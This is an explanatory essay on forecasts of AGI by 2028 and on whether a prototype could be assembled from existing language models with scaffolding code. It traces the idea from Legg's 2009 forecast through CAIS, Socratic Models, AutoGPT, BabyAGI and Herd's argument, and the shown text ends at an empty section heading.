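# AGI by 2028, and whether a prototype could be assembled from existing models

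## What the two claims say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches people across most cognitive work, from writing and planning to programming and research. Researchers don't agree on a test for it or on when it will arrive. Some forecasters expect it by 2028. Some of them, along with other people, think a first version wouldn't need a new kind of AI. They think someone could build it from existing models, using ordinary code to connect them and give them memory, tools and a work loop.

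The date claim is that AGI will exist by 2028. The assembly claim is that a prototype could be built from existing models plus code. A prototype here means a system general enough to attempt most cognitive tasks, even if it is unreliable, slow or expensive. The two claims are separate, though the same people often make both.

If the assembly claim is true, early dates become likely, because a prototype would require only engineering of a kind that many well-funded companies do. They would still not be certain, since a company might hold a system back, or a clumsy prototype might not meet a given forecaster's definition of AGI. A forecaster can also expect an early date without accepting the assembly claim. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). But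 in an April interview he named continual learning (keeping new skills gained during use), memory and reasoning as problems that researchers still have to solve, so his early date depends on research that he expects to succeed.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two claims are related. Suppose someone gives the assembly claim a 30% chance of being true, and expects AGI by 2028 with 80% probability if it is true and 20% if it is false. The overall chance of AGI by 2028 is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%. If 2028 ends without AGI, the probability of the assembly claim falls from 30% to about 10% by Bayes' rule. If AGI does arrive in time, the probability rises to about 63%, which is well short of proof because a new kind of model could also have reached AGI.

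### A frozen model and the loop around it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) explains that a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that improves a score, until the model does its training task well. The developer then stops training and releases the model. From then on the model is frozen, meaning that its weights don't change when people use it. Anything the model seems to learn during a conversation is held in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and is lost once that text is gone.

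Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ran a test in which this matters. It had several 2026 models play the card game Earthborne Rangers 10 or 30 times, gave them the rulebook, told them that only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted, and encouraged them to take notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below the expert human score of 20 out of 21. People may need dozens of playthroughs to master the game, so 30 is not many. Still, a person would normally get somewhat better in that time, and taking notes did not help the models do the same.

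A scaffold is the code around a model that runs it in a loop and gives it tools, memory and checks. (Other writers call it a wrapper or a harness.) A model plus a scaffold that pursues a goal over many steps is an agent. Stripped down, the loop looks like this:

```
goal  = the user's request
notes = empty

repeat:
    read goal and notes
    action = model(goal, notes, available tools)
    result = run(action)
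    add action and result to notes
    if check(goal, notes) passes: stop
    if steps > 50: stop and report failure
```

For example, a parent might want a Saturday-morning swimming class for a seven-year-old, under £15 and within twenty minutes' drive, with the first session in the family calendar. On the first pass, the notes are empty, and the model returns a line of text asking for a search for nearby children's swimming classes. The scaffold runs the search and stores the results, which list three pools, in the notes. The check finds no calendar entry, so the loop repeats. The model now receives the list of pools and returns a request for the first pool's timetable, which shows that the class is full. The scaffold adds this to the notes. The second pool has a place, but a map tool shows that it is 25 minutes away. The third pool meets the requirements, so the model returns an instruction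 to write the calendar entry. The check finds the entry, and the loop stops.

The model made all the judgments here, but the scaffold stored the facts. If the scaffold had not stored the fact that the first class was full, the model might well have returned to that class on every pass. If the parent makes the same request next term, the agent won't have the old notes unless someone wrote code to keep them.

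Existing products have trouble with this storing step. When a long job overflows the context window, the model commonly summarises its work so far. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its September 2026 flagship model, each summary can drop details, such as why an attempted repair failed. OpenAI therefore gave Codex, its coding agent, an experimental feature that saves notes across context windows and keeps older windows searchable.

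The checking step can matter even more. As Aguirre points out, a task of 20 steps needs about 97% reliability at each step to succeed half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). If a check catches four errors in five and allows one retry, each step succeeds with probability 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.97 ≈ 0.993, and the whole task with probability about 0.87. The assembly claim is attractive because gains like this don't require changing the model's weights. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent, that a retry can undo them, and that the check never rejects good work. If the same model does the checking, it may well miss its own mistakes.

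### Three strengths of the assembly claim

People who speak of "existing models" can mean three things. On the strongest reading, today's models are good enough without further training, and only the right code is missing. On a middle reading, today's models would be good enough if their developers trained them further to work in scaffolds, for example to keep useful notes or recover when a tool fails. On the weakest reading, the loop is the right design, but only later models will be good enough to run in it.

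The readings imply different dates. If frozen models suffice, a prototype could appear within months of somebody finding the right code. If later models are needed, the wait depends on how many generations it takes, and Aguirre estimates that each generation takes one to two years to develop. Starting from late 2026, that leaves time for one or perhaps two generations by the end of 2028.

Many statements of the claim do not specify how strong a version is meant. LessWrong's *Language model cognitive architecture*, a reference entry that Seth Herd last edited in September 2024, describes systems in which a language model acts as a "cognitive engine" and other components fill the gaps in its abilities. It calls such systems arguably a likely candidate for the first AGIs, but it does not specify which language model they would use, and it notes that the memory components of the time were quite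 limited. The meaning of "today's models" also depends on the date. Someone who made the strong claim in 2023 was talking about much weaker models than someone who makes it in 2026.

For each ability that he found lacking in mid-2024 models, Aguirre estimated how likely it was to reach human level through scaling up the same methods, through adding known techniques, or only through new techniques. For agency, the pursuit of goals through action, he gave 5%, 90% and 5% respectively, and remarked that language models "can be made agents via wrappers". He gave planning 10%, 85% and 5%. For world models, the internal pictures of how things work that people keep updating, he gave 20%, 50% and 30%.

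Scaling corresponds to the weakest reading of the assembly claim. Known techniques span the other two, because Aguirre includes both scaffolding and retraining, the distinction that separates the strong reading from the middle one. A need for new techniques would count against all three readings, at least until somebody built those techniques into a later model. Aguirre concludes that scaling and known techniques are "quite on-track" for broadly above-human intelligence, but his own figures are less encouraging. He puts the chance of needing something new at 5% each for planning, truthfulness and agency, 10% for flexible problem-solving, 20% for abstraction and 30% for world models. If these were independent, the chance that none of the six needs something new would be only 43%. He says that the abilities tend to rise together, which raises that figure, but it cannot exceed 70%, the figure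 for world models alone. A prototype could, however, make do with less than human-level performance on some of these abilities.

One can test the readings by holding one part fixed and changing the other. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of how well AI handles unfamiliar tasks, did this by running GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored at best 62.7% in a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. In a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories, the best score was 99.9%, at lower cost. Changing only the code had a large effect, but OpenAI designed those context features for its own models, so the result does not cleanly separate the strong reading from the middle one.

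The opposite experiment keeps the scaffold plain and changes the model. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a review of earlier predictions, records that Claude Opus 4.7 first finished the video game Pokémon Red in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over several months. Its successor, Fable, finished the related FireRed the following month in about 50 hours of play. The games differ, so the comparison is rough, but a gain of that size under a generic scaffold favours the weakest reading, that the improvement came from better models.

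### What would count as AGI

Whether an assembled system counts as AGI depends on the standard used, and there are many. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) states that no generally accepted empirical test exists. Some proposals grade a system on each ability separately, such as a 2025 score that covers ten abilities. Most forecasts use a simpler standard.

Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Legg gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after it. On the Dwarkesh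 Podcast in 2023, he said that a machine is AGI for practical purposes if people try and fail to find a cognitive task on which it performs below human level. This test is demanding because a single persistent weakness is enough to fail it.

Hassabis sets an even higher standard for AGI. He requires all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the ability to develop a theory like general relativity or create a new genre of art, as well as physical skill (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*).

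Metaculus, a site that pools the probability estimates of its users, has written its definitions as lists of tests. Its lower bar, now known as "weakly general AI", goes back to Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. One system must

- reliably pass a Turing test (judges chat with it and try to tell it from a person) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an old chatbot award;
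- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play.

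Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces four requirements for the higher bar, "first general AI system". The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio, and assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari when equipped with suitable robot hardware. It must also answer questions across many academic subjects with 90% mean accuracy and at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy from March 2026, no longer includes the 75% minimum, so the requirements for this bar have changed slightly too.

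Both lists require the system to be "unified", which bears directly on the assembly claim. It must be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress during a game, and it cannot be "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one of the tests. A chess engine, an exam solver and a chatbot behind a common menu would fail. One language model in a loop with general tools would probably pass, though the wording is open to interpretation. In a dispute over the lower bar, the question's author and two experts decide by vote.

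The clause also rules out combining passes by different models. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a tally by Ethan Mollick in which three of the four weak criteria are already met and only the Atari game is left. But the tally credits GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, so it doesn't show that any single system has passed all three. The Atari game also may not be the main obstacle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent.

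Another standard, which would matter to employers, is whether the system can replace remote workers. Aguirre's version requires AGI to do any job that people do mainly by computer or phone at least as well as they do. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*, asks for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The remote-worker standard doesn't require assembling a model Ferrari, but it does require skills that exam-like tests leave out, such as learning a firm's habits over months.

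GPT-6 Astra shows how far the choice matters. After its release Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too; neither, as AGI Society notes, named a definition. With definitions in hand, the same model gets quite different verdicts:

| Standard | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Aguirre's "weak" AGI: average human level at general tasks | Passes with ease; Aguirre already put o1 and Claude 3.5 in this class in March 2025 |
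| Legg's minimal AGI | Not reached: Legg called such declarations premature in September 2026 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Unsettled: high mathematics scores cover the SAT part, but one system has to show all four |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Not shown: tests on a computer say nothing about the model car |
| Replacement of remote workers | Well short: 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, two tests of practical computer work |

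CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* is the source for Legg's verdict. The remote-work row is the weakest, because a 59.3% score does not mean the model could do 59.3% of jobs. If every job includes a few of the tasks it fails, it might not be able to do any of them unsupervised.

### How to read a forecast date

Definitions alone can move a forecast by years. In October 2025, the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) stood at October 2027, while the site's forecast for the first general AI system stood at June 2033. Even with a fixed definition, a single date can mean several things.

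Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 4% chance of arriving in 2026, 10% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 11% in 2029, 9% in 2030 and 7% in 2031, and spreads the other 44% thinly over later years and the possibility that it never arrives. The most likely single year, the mode, is 2028. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, falls in 2031. Both accurately summarize the same forecast, and a headline writer could use either.

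Forecasts of AGI tend to have this lopsided shape because the date cannot be in the past but can be very far in the future. In August 2025, the forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of July 2032. A quarter of the probability fell before 28 November 2027, less than five years before the median, and another quarter fell from December 2041 onward, more than nine years after it.

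Other forecasts depend on something else happening first. Legg's "three to six years" for full AGI starts from minimal AGI, whenever that comes. In October 2025, Metaculus users put the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence at 32.8 months, with a range from 9 to 135 months, but that estimate also doesn't include a date for weak AGI. Many forecasts that look unconditional have a less obvious condition. Aguirre's short timelines, for example, hold if "we stay on this course", and he argues in his essay that governments should leave it.

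The word "by" is also ambiguous, because "by 2028" can mean by the start of the year or by its end. The invented forecaster above gives AGI a 14% probability by the start of 2028 and 29% by the end. When Legg said in mid-September 2026 that he was still comfortable with 50% by 2028, he was allowing either about fifteen months or about twenty-seven, depending on which he meant. The Tom's Guide headline about Hassabis uses "by 2028", but the article gives his estimate as 2028 or 2029.

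## 2009 to 2022: an early date of 2028 and the first systems joined from several models

In 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg was giving dates close to 2028 for AGI. Wood (2009) reported in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* that Legg ended a talk in London on Halloween that year with a slide about "a vision of the early 2020's". Five weeks later, Legg explained his reasoning on his blog.

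*Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years and extended the trend. This gave about 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020 and, even with slower growth after that, 10²⁰ before 2030. Legg concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back any longer, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Faster computers would help here too, by making it easier to search for algorithms and allowing less efficient ones to work.

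He looked to the brain for the algorithms. Leading neuroscientists told him that they had a good idea of how it learns from reward, and he took this as a hint about how to design an AGI. The cortex was harder, and he expected neuroscience to be little help with it for at least five years. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce a substitute for the cortex from deep belief networks (an early kind of deep neural network) and similar methods.

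The year 2028 can't be calculated from any of this, because the trend line shows only when machines might be fast enough, not when somebody will know what to run on them. By 2009, Legg had been predicting for ten years that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. That year he tried to quantify his beliefs more carefully. He still thought 2025 was the most likely year, but the probability he gave to the 2030s raised the average to 2028. He put a 90% chance on AGI arriving between 2018 and 2036.

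Carl Shulman objected in the comments that other people with comparable knowledge would give quite different dates, so Legg could not justify such a narrow 90% range without explaining why they were wrong. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI gave similar estimates, though he admitted that selection bias was quite likely. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience who strongly disagreed. Legg answered that Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, was unlikely to help much. Shulman seems to have had the stronger argument, because Legg's reasons for discounting people who disagreed are a weak basis for being 90% sure.

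### Why a mean of 2028 is not "50% by 2028"

In his next two yearly reviews, Legg described the forecast as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming no disaster on the scale of a nuclear war. This means that the logarithm of the waiting time until AGI follows a bell curve, so the forecast has a long tail of late dates.

Two numbers, μ and σ, fix a log-normal curve. Its mode is e^(μ − σ²), its median is e^μ and its mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). Legg published the forecast on 7 December 2009, so it is simplest to count years from the start of 2010. If "2025" and "2028" mean the start of those years, the mode is 15 years and the mean is 18. Then:

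```
mean / mode = e^(3σ²/2) = 18 / 15 = 1.2
σ²          = (2/3) × ln 1.2       ≈ 0.122   (σ ≈ 0.349)
median      = mean × e^(−σ²/2)     ≈ 18 × 0.941 ≈ 16.9 years
```

The median falls in December 2026, more than a year before the mean, because a few very late dates make the mean much later without moving the median. The same curve gives a 57% chance of AGI by the start of 2028 and 63% by the end of that year.

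In 2023, Legg told Dwarkesh Patel that AGI had a 50-50 chance of arriving by 2028. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* reported that year that he had first announced those odds on his blog in 2011, but the 2011 post gives 2028 as a mean, which implies somewhat better odds. Legg did give a 50% chance by 2028 in answers to an emailed questionnaire at about the time of the post, along with 10% by 2018 and 90% by 2050.

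Those answers don't fit the curve, which reaches 90% in 2036. The curve also gives a 90% range of mid-2019 to early 2040, while his original range was 2018 to 2036. No single log-normal distribution matches everything he said, so the fitted percentages are rough.

Still, the curve is good enough to answer a practical question. Suppose 2026 ends without AGI. What chance does the old forecast leave for the next two years? The curve puts 50.4% of the probability before the end of 2026 and 62.9% before the end of 2028. Dividing the difference by the probability that is left gives

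(0.629 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) ≈ 25%.

This assumes that the fit is right, that AGI in Legg's sense hasn't arrived by 31 December 2026, and that no catastrophe intervenes. It also ignores everything else learned since 2009, to show what the old forecast implies by itself. The result doesn't depend much on the choice of dates. If "2025" and "2028" mean the middle of those years, the median moves to mid-2027 and the answer is 24%. Starting from the 2011 post, dated 31 December, gives 27%. Using the questionnaire changes the result more. If the 40 percentage points between the end of 2018 and the end of 2028 are spread evenly, 42% of the probability falls before the end of 2026, leaving 58%, and the chance for the following two years is 8/58, or about 14%.

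In September 2026, Legg was still comfortable with a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, although the time left had shrunk from about seventeen years to little more than two. On his old curve, the probability should have fallen by about half, so he must either have taken the progress since then as strong evidence that AGI is close or have adopted a less demanding definition of it. His recent figure is for minimal AGI, which may be easier to reach than the "roughly human level" of 2009.

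### General ability from many services

In the 2011 post, Legg also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all learned rather than programmed, and would solve simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019, researchers had rudimentary versions of each ability, but apparently nobody had tried to combine them all in one system. Some readers later nominated Gato, a single network from May 2022 that DeepMind trained on many kinds of task. If Gato counts, the prediction was a little over two years late. Researchers could also leave the abilities in separate systems and connect them.

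Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had worked out a version of that alternative, which he called comprehensive AI services (CAIS). In his slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he wrote that "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, image recognition and engineering design. Some services would coordinate others, so that a complex job could be split among specialists. If the collection could also develop new services whenever it needed them, he argued, it would already amount to general intelligence, without any single agent that could do everything.

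A collection like this needs a way to send each task to the right service. Drexler proposed giving every task and every service a position in a space with many dimensions, with each service close to the tasks it does well. A request to label the objects in a photograph of a desert would land near a service for desert scenes, which the system would pick. He cited an existing algorithm that could find the 100 nearest matches among more than ten million entries in milliseconds. If nothing suitable was nearby, a slower service that needs more resources would train a new model to fill the gap. Services that carry out AI research more broadly would back up that one.

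The scheme's generality depends on these last services, since without them the collection can only do what somebody has already built. Drexler argues that they are possible because advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks, and AI research consists of human tasks. The argument depends almost entirely on the first premise, which he states as a hypothesis. He also expected human insight to be needed "for some time to come", both for fundamental innovations and for defining what an automated search should search through. He gave no date for the finished system.

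Drexler preferred many parts for reasons of software engineering and safety. Developers can test a stable component with a narrow job before they release it, which is much harder with an agent that keeps changing itself. But his proposal is only loosely related to the claim that existing models suffice, because it relies on training new ones.

Reviewing *Reframing Superintelligence* four years later, Drexler wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that a single general system would be too complex, though he didn't think it was decisive. Language models also made it look easier to assemble a system from existing parts, because one model could fill many of the roles and a builder no longer needed thousands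 of narrow services and a way to choose among them.

### A prototype AGI from GPT-3 and code

In *Coming Soon* (2021), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, David Shapiro announced in August that his book *Natural Language Cognitive Architecture: A Prototype Artificial General Intelligence* was out. The book proposes building the prototype from ordinary code and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its description on Barnes & Noble begins "Artificial General Intelligence has arrived" and promises a roadmap for readers to build their own.

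In the text that Barnes & Noble carries, Shapiro argued that the new models could already reason but lacked long-term memory and organisation, so they needed a framework to handle memory and tasks. In *Natural Language Cognitive Architecture*, a forum user, frankinstien (2021), describes two loops in the design. The outer loop takes in what happens in the environment, much like the loop in the swimming-class example. The inner loop is a stream of reflection on what the outer loop has taken in and on its own earlier conclusions. For instance, if a user mentioned that her father was ill, the outer loop could write a reply, while the inner loop might later infer that she would probably need time off.

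This is the strong version of the assembly claim, made two years before the claim became popular. The book's publicity gives no test results to support it and mentions only Shapiro's "hundreds of experiments". The diagnosis has held up much better than the announcement, since memory is still a weak point of agents in 2026. If GPT-3 and a good framework had been enough for AGI, the far stronger models of the next five years should have made that obvious, but Legg was still calling such announcements premature in September 2026.

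### Socratic Models: joining models through text

Zeng, Attarian and colleagues at Google (2022) took a more modest approach in *Socratic Models* and measured the results. They connected image, audio and language models by passing text between them, without further training. They thought this could combine different kinds of knowledge, because image models were trained on captioned pictures and language models on material that rarely comes with pictures, such as exam questions, spreadsheets and code. Connecting the models this way would also avoid retraining very large models, which is expensive and can make them less robust on unfamiliar data, and it would let the system use live sources such as web search.

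One of their examples works out what a person wearing a camera is doing:

1. The image model picks out the place and the objects in view.
2. The language model receives these as text and lists sounds that one might hear there.
3. The audio model scores the sounds against the recording and keeps the likeliest.
4. The language model, now with the sights and the sound, lists possible activities.
5. The image model ranks the activities against the picture.
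6. The language model writes a summary.

Some of the models cannot generate text. CLIP, the image model, only scores how well text fits a picture, so the code supplied a long list of category names and kept the best-scoring ones.

The clearest measurement comes from a test of finding the right caption for a video. An earlier method, which used only CLIP to compare the video's frames with every caption, ranked the right one first 40.3% of the time. Zeng and colleagues kept the same CLIP scores and added the soundtrack. A speech recogniser transcribed it, GPT-3 condensed the transcript into a short caption, and another language model, RoBERTa, scored how close that caption was to each candidate. The system then multiplied the RoBERTa score by the CLIP score.

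Suppose a man is talking in a kitchen. CLIP might give 0.30 to "a man talks in a kitchen" and 0.28 to "a man explains how to bake bread", and choose the first. If the transcript is about dough, the text scores might be 0.4 and 0.7. The products are then 0.12 and 0.196, and the second caption wins. (These scores are invented.)

The combined system put the right caption first 44.7% of the time. The overall gain was small because the method could only help when there was enough speech to transcribe, and it fell back on CLIP otherwise. On the 1,007 of 2,990 videos with long transcripts, accuracy rose from 41.5% to 54.9%. A gain of 13.4 points on a third of the videos comes to about 4.5 points overall, so the added models account for practically all of the improvement. The best system trained specifically for this test scored 54.6% on the full set.

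The results for describing pictures are less impressive. On a standard captioning test, the joined system scored 44.5, compared with 18.0 for the best previous method without training on the task and 152.4 for a system with such training. On a second test, which supplied a paragraph from the accompanying article with each picture, it beat a specially trained system by 38.9 to 11.3. However, the language model did about as well on that test with only the article, so the image model may have contributed very little.

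Zeng and colleagues also turned first-person video into a written log of the day, which a language model could use to answer questions such as when the wearer last drank coffee. The log is an early form of the notes that a scaffold keeps. The researchers showed examples of successful answers but didn't measure how often the answers were right.

Passing information between the models as text lost detail. The captions often left out the colour of a shirt, the expression on a face or the position of one object relative to another, and the language model could not recover these details. Mistakes in one model also passed to the next. The biggest gap for a prototype AGI, though, was that the system relied on people to control it. The researchers wrote a separate script for each application, fixing which model ran when and what text it received, so a person had to write a new script for each new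 kind of task. AutoGPT and HuggingGPT gave that job to the language model in 2023.

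## 2023: language models run in loops, and the argument that the ingredients existed

HuggingGPT, which researchers at Zhejiang University and Microsoft released in spring 2023, still passed text between specialist models, but nobody had to write a new script for each application. Suppose a user uploads a photograph and wants to hear how many dogs are in it. The system takes four steps:

1. ChatGPT splits the request into tasks, here detecting the dogs and turning the count into speech, and works out which has to come first.
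2. The code shows ChatGPT descriptions of models from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, and ChatGPT picks one for each task.
3. The code runs the chosen models and collects their results.
4. ChatGPT reads the results and writes the answer.

To add a tool to HuggingGPT, a developer only had to supply a description and some examples of how to call it. The descriptions did not all fit in ChatGPT's context window, so the code narrowed the list before ChatGPT chose a tool. Some tool calls still failed. HuggingGPT stopped once it had answered a request, while two other programs from the same spring were meant to keep going until they reached a goal.

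### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the small Edinburgh company Significant Gravitas, put AutoGPT on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023 (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). The user entered one or more goals. AutoGPT used a prewritten prompt to have GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, break them into subgoals and choose an action, such as a web search. The code carried out the action and called GPT-4 again to check whether the subgoal was complete. If it wasn't, AutoGPT tried again, and otherwise it moved on to the next one. The program's own description, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, also lists file storage and short-term and long-term memory. AutoGPT normally asked the user to approve each action, but it could run unattended in continuous mode.

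The long-term memory compensated for the limited context window. The code saved text from earlier steps and converted each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings got similar numbers. At each new step, it fetched the passages whose numbers were closest to those of the current situation and pasted them into the prompt. (Drexler had proposed much the same search for matching tasks to services.) *Auto-GPT* users could keep this memory on their own computer, put it in an outside database or switch it off.

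Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle who was not a professional programmer, created BabyAGI. According to Kahn, Nakajima wanted GPT-4 to run an entire company by itself, and he realised only after a friend had named the prototype "babyAGI" that it would work better as an agent for smaller tasks. The version he published has 140 lines, of which 105 are code, according to *BabyAGI*.

It works through a to-do list. The user supplies an objective and a first task. One call to the model answers the task at the top of the list, and the code stores the answer in memory. Another call proposes new tasks based on that answer, and a third sorts the list by priority. Then the cycle repeats.

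If the objective is "organise a street party" and the first task is "list what needs doing", the answer might mention closing the road. The next call would then add the task "ask the council to close the road", and the one after that would move it to the top of the list. But the original BabyAGI could not contact the council. It could only write text about doing so and save the text as the result, and later tasks would then build on a request that nobody had sent. The *BabyAGI User Guide* from LangChain, which makes software for chaining prompts together, describes a program that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". LangChain and several other developers soon wrote versions that could act on the internet.

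### What happened when people used them

Two weeks after AutoGPT's release, Kahn found people using programs like it to look for sales leads, research products, prepare for podcasts, and write and debug software. Much of this evidence came from videos and posts by enthusiastic users, who had little reason to publish their failures. The most immediate problem was cost, because a program running in a continuous loop keeps making calls to GPT-4 that the user must pay for, whether or not it makes progress.

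Seth Herd wrote in 2023 that AutoGPT had accomplished little of real use, although he was among the most hopeful observers of such systems and later edited LessWrong's entry on them. It got stuck in loops, strayed from its goal and wrote buggy code. But he was impressed that it tried a new approach after a failure without anyone telling it to. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at the funder Open Philanthropy, later recalled in the comments on *AI Timelines* that agents in 2023 were starting to manage tasks that take a person a few minutes, such as looking something up on Wikipedia or searching a file system.

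In November 2023, Mialon and colleagues released GAIA, a test of 466 questions that a patient person can answer with a web browser and some files. People got 92% right. GPT-4 with plug-ins got 15%, even though the researchers had picked the plug-ins by hand to suit each question. AutoGPT, which had to choose its own actions, answered about one in seven of the easiest questions and almost none of the others. By February 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 67% for Deep Research, an agent it had trained specifically to browse the web. This large improvement came from further training as well as better code, so it supports the middle reading of the assembly claim more than the strong one.

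Neither program grew into the general worker that its name suggested. The catalogue entry Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI* shows that the original is now in an archive. AutoGPT has become a platform on which people build and run agents for particular workflows, and Ecosyste.ms' *AutoGPT* lists nearly 46,000 copies of its code that other developers have made on GitHub. So many people could change the loop that the failure to produce a prototype AGI from GPT-4 is fairly strong evidence that GPT-4 lacked more than the right code.

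### Herd's argument that the parts strengthen one another

Herd had spent about twenty years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, and he saw AutoGPT as a crude version of something he recognised. He compared a language model to a person with excellent automatic language processing who lacks four things:

- goal-direction, the ability to pursue an aim over time;
- executive function, which covers stopping to think, checking results and returning to the main goal after a distraction;
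- episodic memory, the recall of particular past experiences;
- sensory processing.

He then pointed out that somebody had already added each of them. AutoGPT split up the user's goals and checked its own progress, and its searchable store of old text served as episodic memory. HuggingGPT could call models that interpret pictures and sound. These additions were primitive, but Herd thought the obvious improvements were easy to make and would reinforce one another, as he believed the corresponding abilities do in people. Progress could be quick because anyone could take part. A scaffold needs only a programmer and some money for model calls, far less than it costs to train a large model.

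Herd concluded that systems of this kind might well become dangerously intelligent before any other form of AGI. He was more careful about dates, and thought that adding these abilities to the models of 2023 was unlikely to bring them to that level. He also acknowledged that the cost of model calls might hold the approach back, or that ever larger models might overtake it. He was therefore arguing that the design is right and that its parts, including the model, will improve, which falls short of the strong reading of the assembly claim.

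The argument's opening diagnosis was reasonable for its time, though it fits some of the four abilities better than others. A frozen model plainly lacked episodic memory. Executive function is less clear-cut. Herd suspected that language models had no real equivalent of it, but accepted that they might have limited forms. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer and to take in images directly. Some of what was missing in 2023 was therefore built into the model itself, rather than into the code around it as Herd had expected.

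It is harder to accept that a component supplies the ability it is named after. To stop AutoGPT from repeating itself, Herd suggested asking the model whether the recent past seemed repetitive. This could well help, and he cited a method that got much better results by having a model criticise and then rewrite its own answer. But the model checking for repetition is the same one that got stuck. The memory component has a similar weakness. It fetches text that resembles the present situation, which is useful for facts, but a person who has done a job thirty times has also become better at it. In Epoch AI's card-game test, models that took notes showed no such improvement, even though they were three years newer. The sensory component loses detail when it turns a photograph into text, as happened in Socratic Models.

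Herd illustrated the claim about mutual reinforcement with an agent that tries to order a hairbrush online and fails. The agent uses executive function, in the form of an extra call to the model, to work out which part of the task went wrong. If the trouble was the order form, it can search its memory for past orders on similar websites. If it could not find a hairbrush, it can search for occasions when the same thing went by another name. The agent needs the diagnosis to decide what to search for, and it needs memories for the diagnosis to draw on.

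The example is convincing, but the same dependence means that two poor components help very little together. Suppose, using invented figures, that the diagnosis is right 60% of the time, that memory then finds something useful 50% of the time, and that a wrong diagnosis never helps by luck. The pair helps in 30% of cases. If a better model raises both figures to 90%, the pair helps in 81%. This would explain why the loops of 2023 disappointed people and why similar loops did much better later. It also means that progress depends mainly on the model, which makes the diagnosis and has to use whatever memory retrieves.

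The comparison with the brain supports the argument less than it seems to, because brain regions develop together and exchange far richer signals than short passages of text. Herd knew this and called text-only memory a substantial limitation, though he thought language might carry enough information for a good deal of cognitive work. That has to be tested, since the existence of human intelligence doesn't show that text is enough.

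His point about low costs has held up best. An investor who was new to GitHub wrote one of the two best-known agents of 2023, and other people were improving it within weeks. This openness sped up the search for good scaffolds but did not make the underlying models cheaper to train.

### Miessler's 60% for 2025 and 90% for 2028

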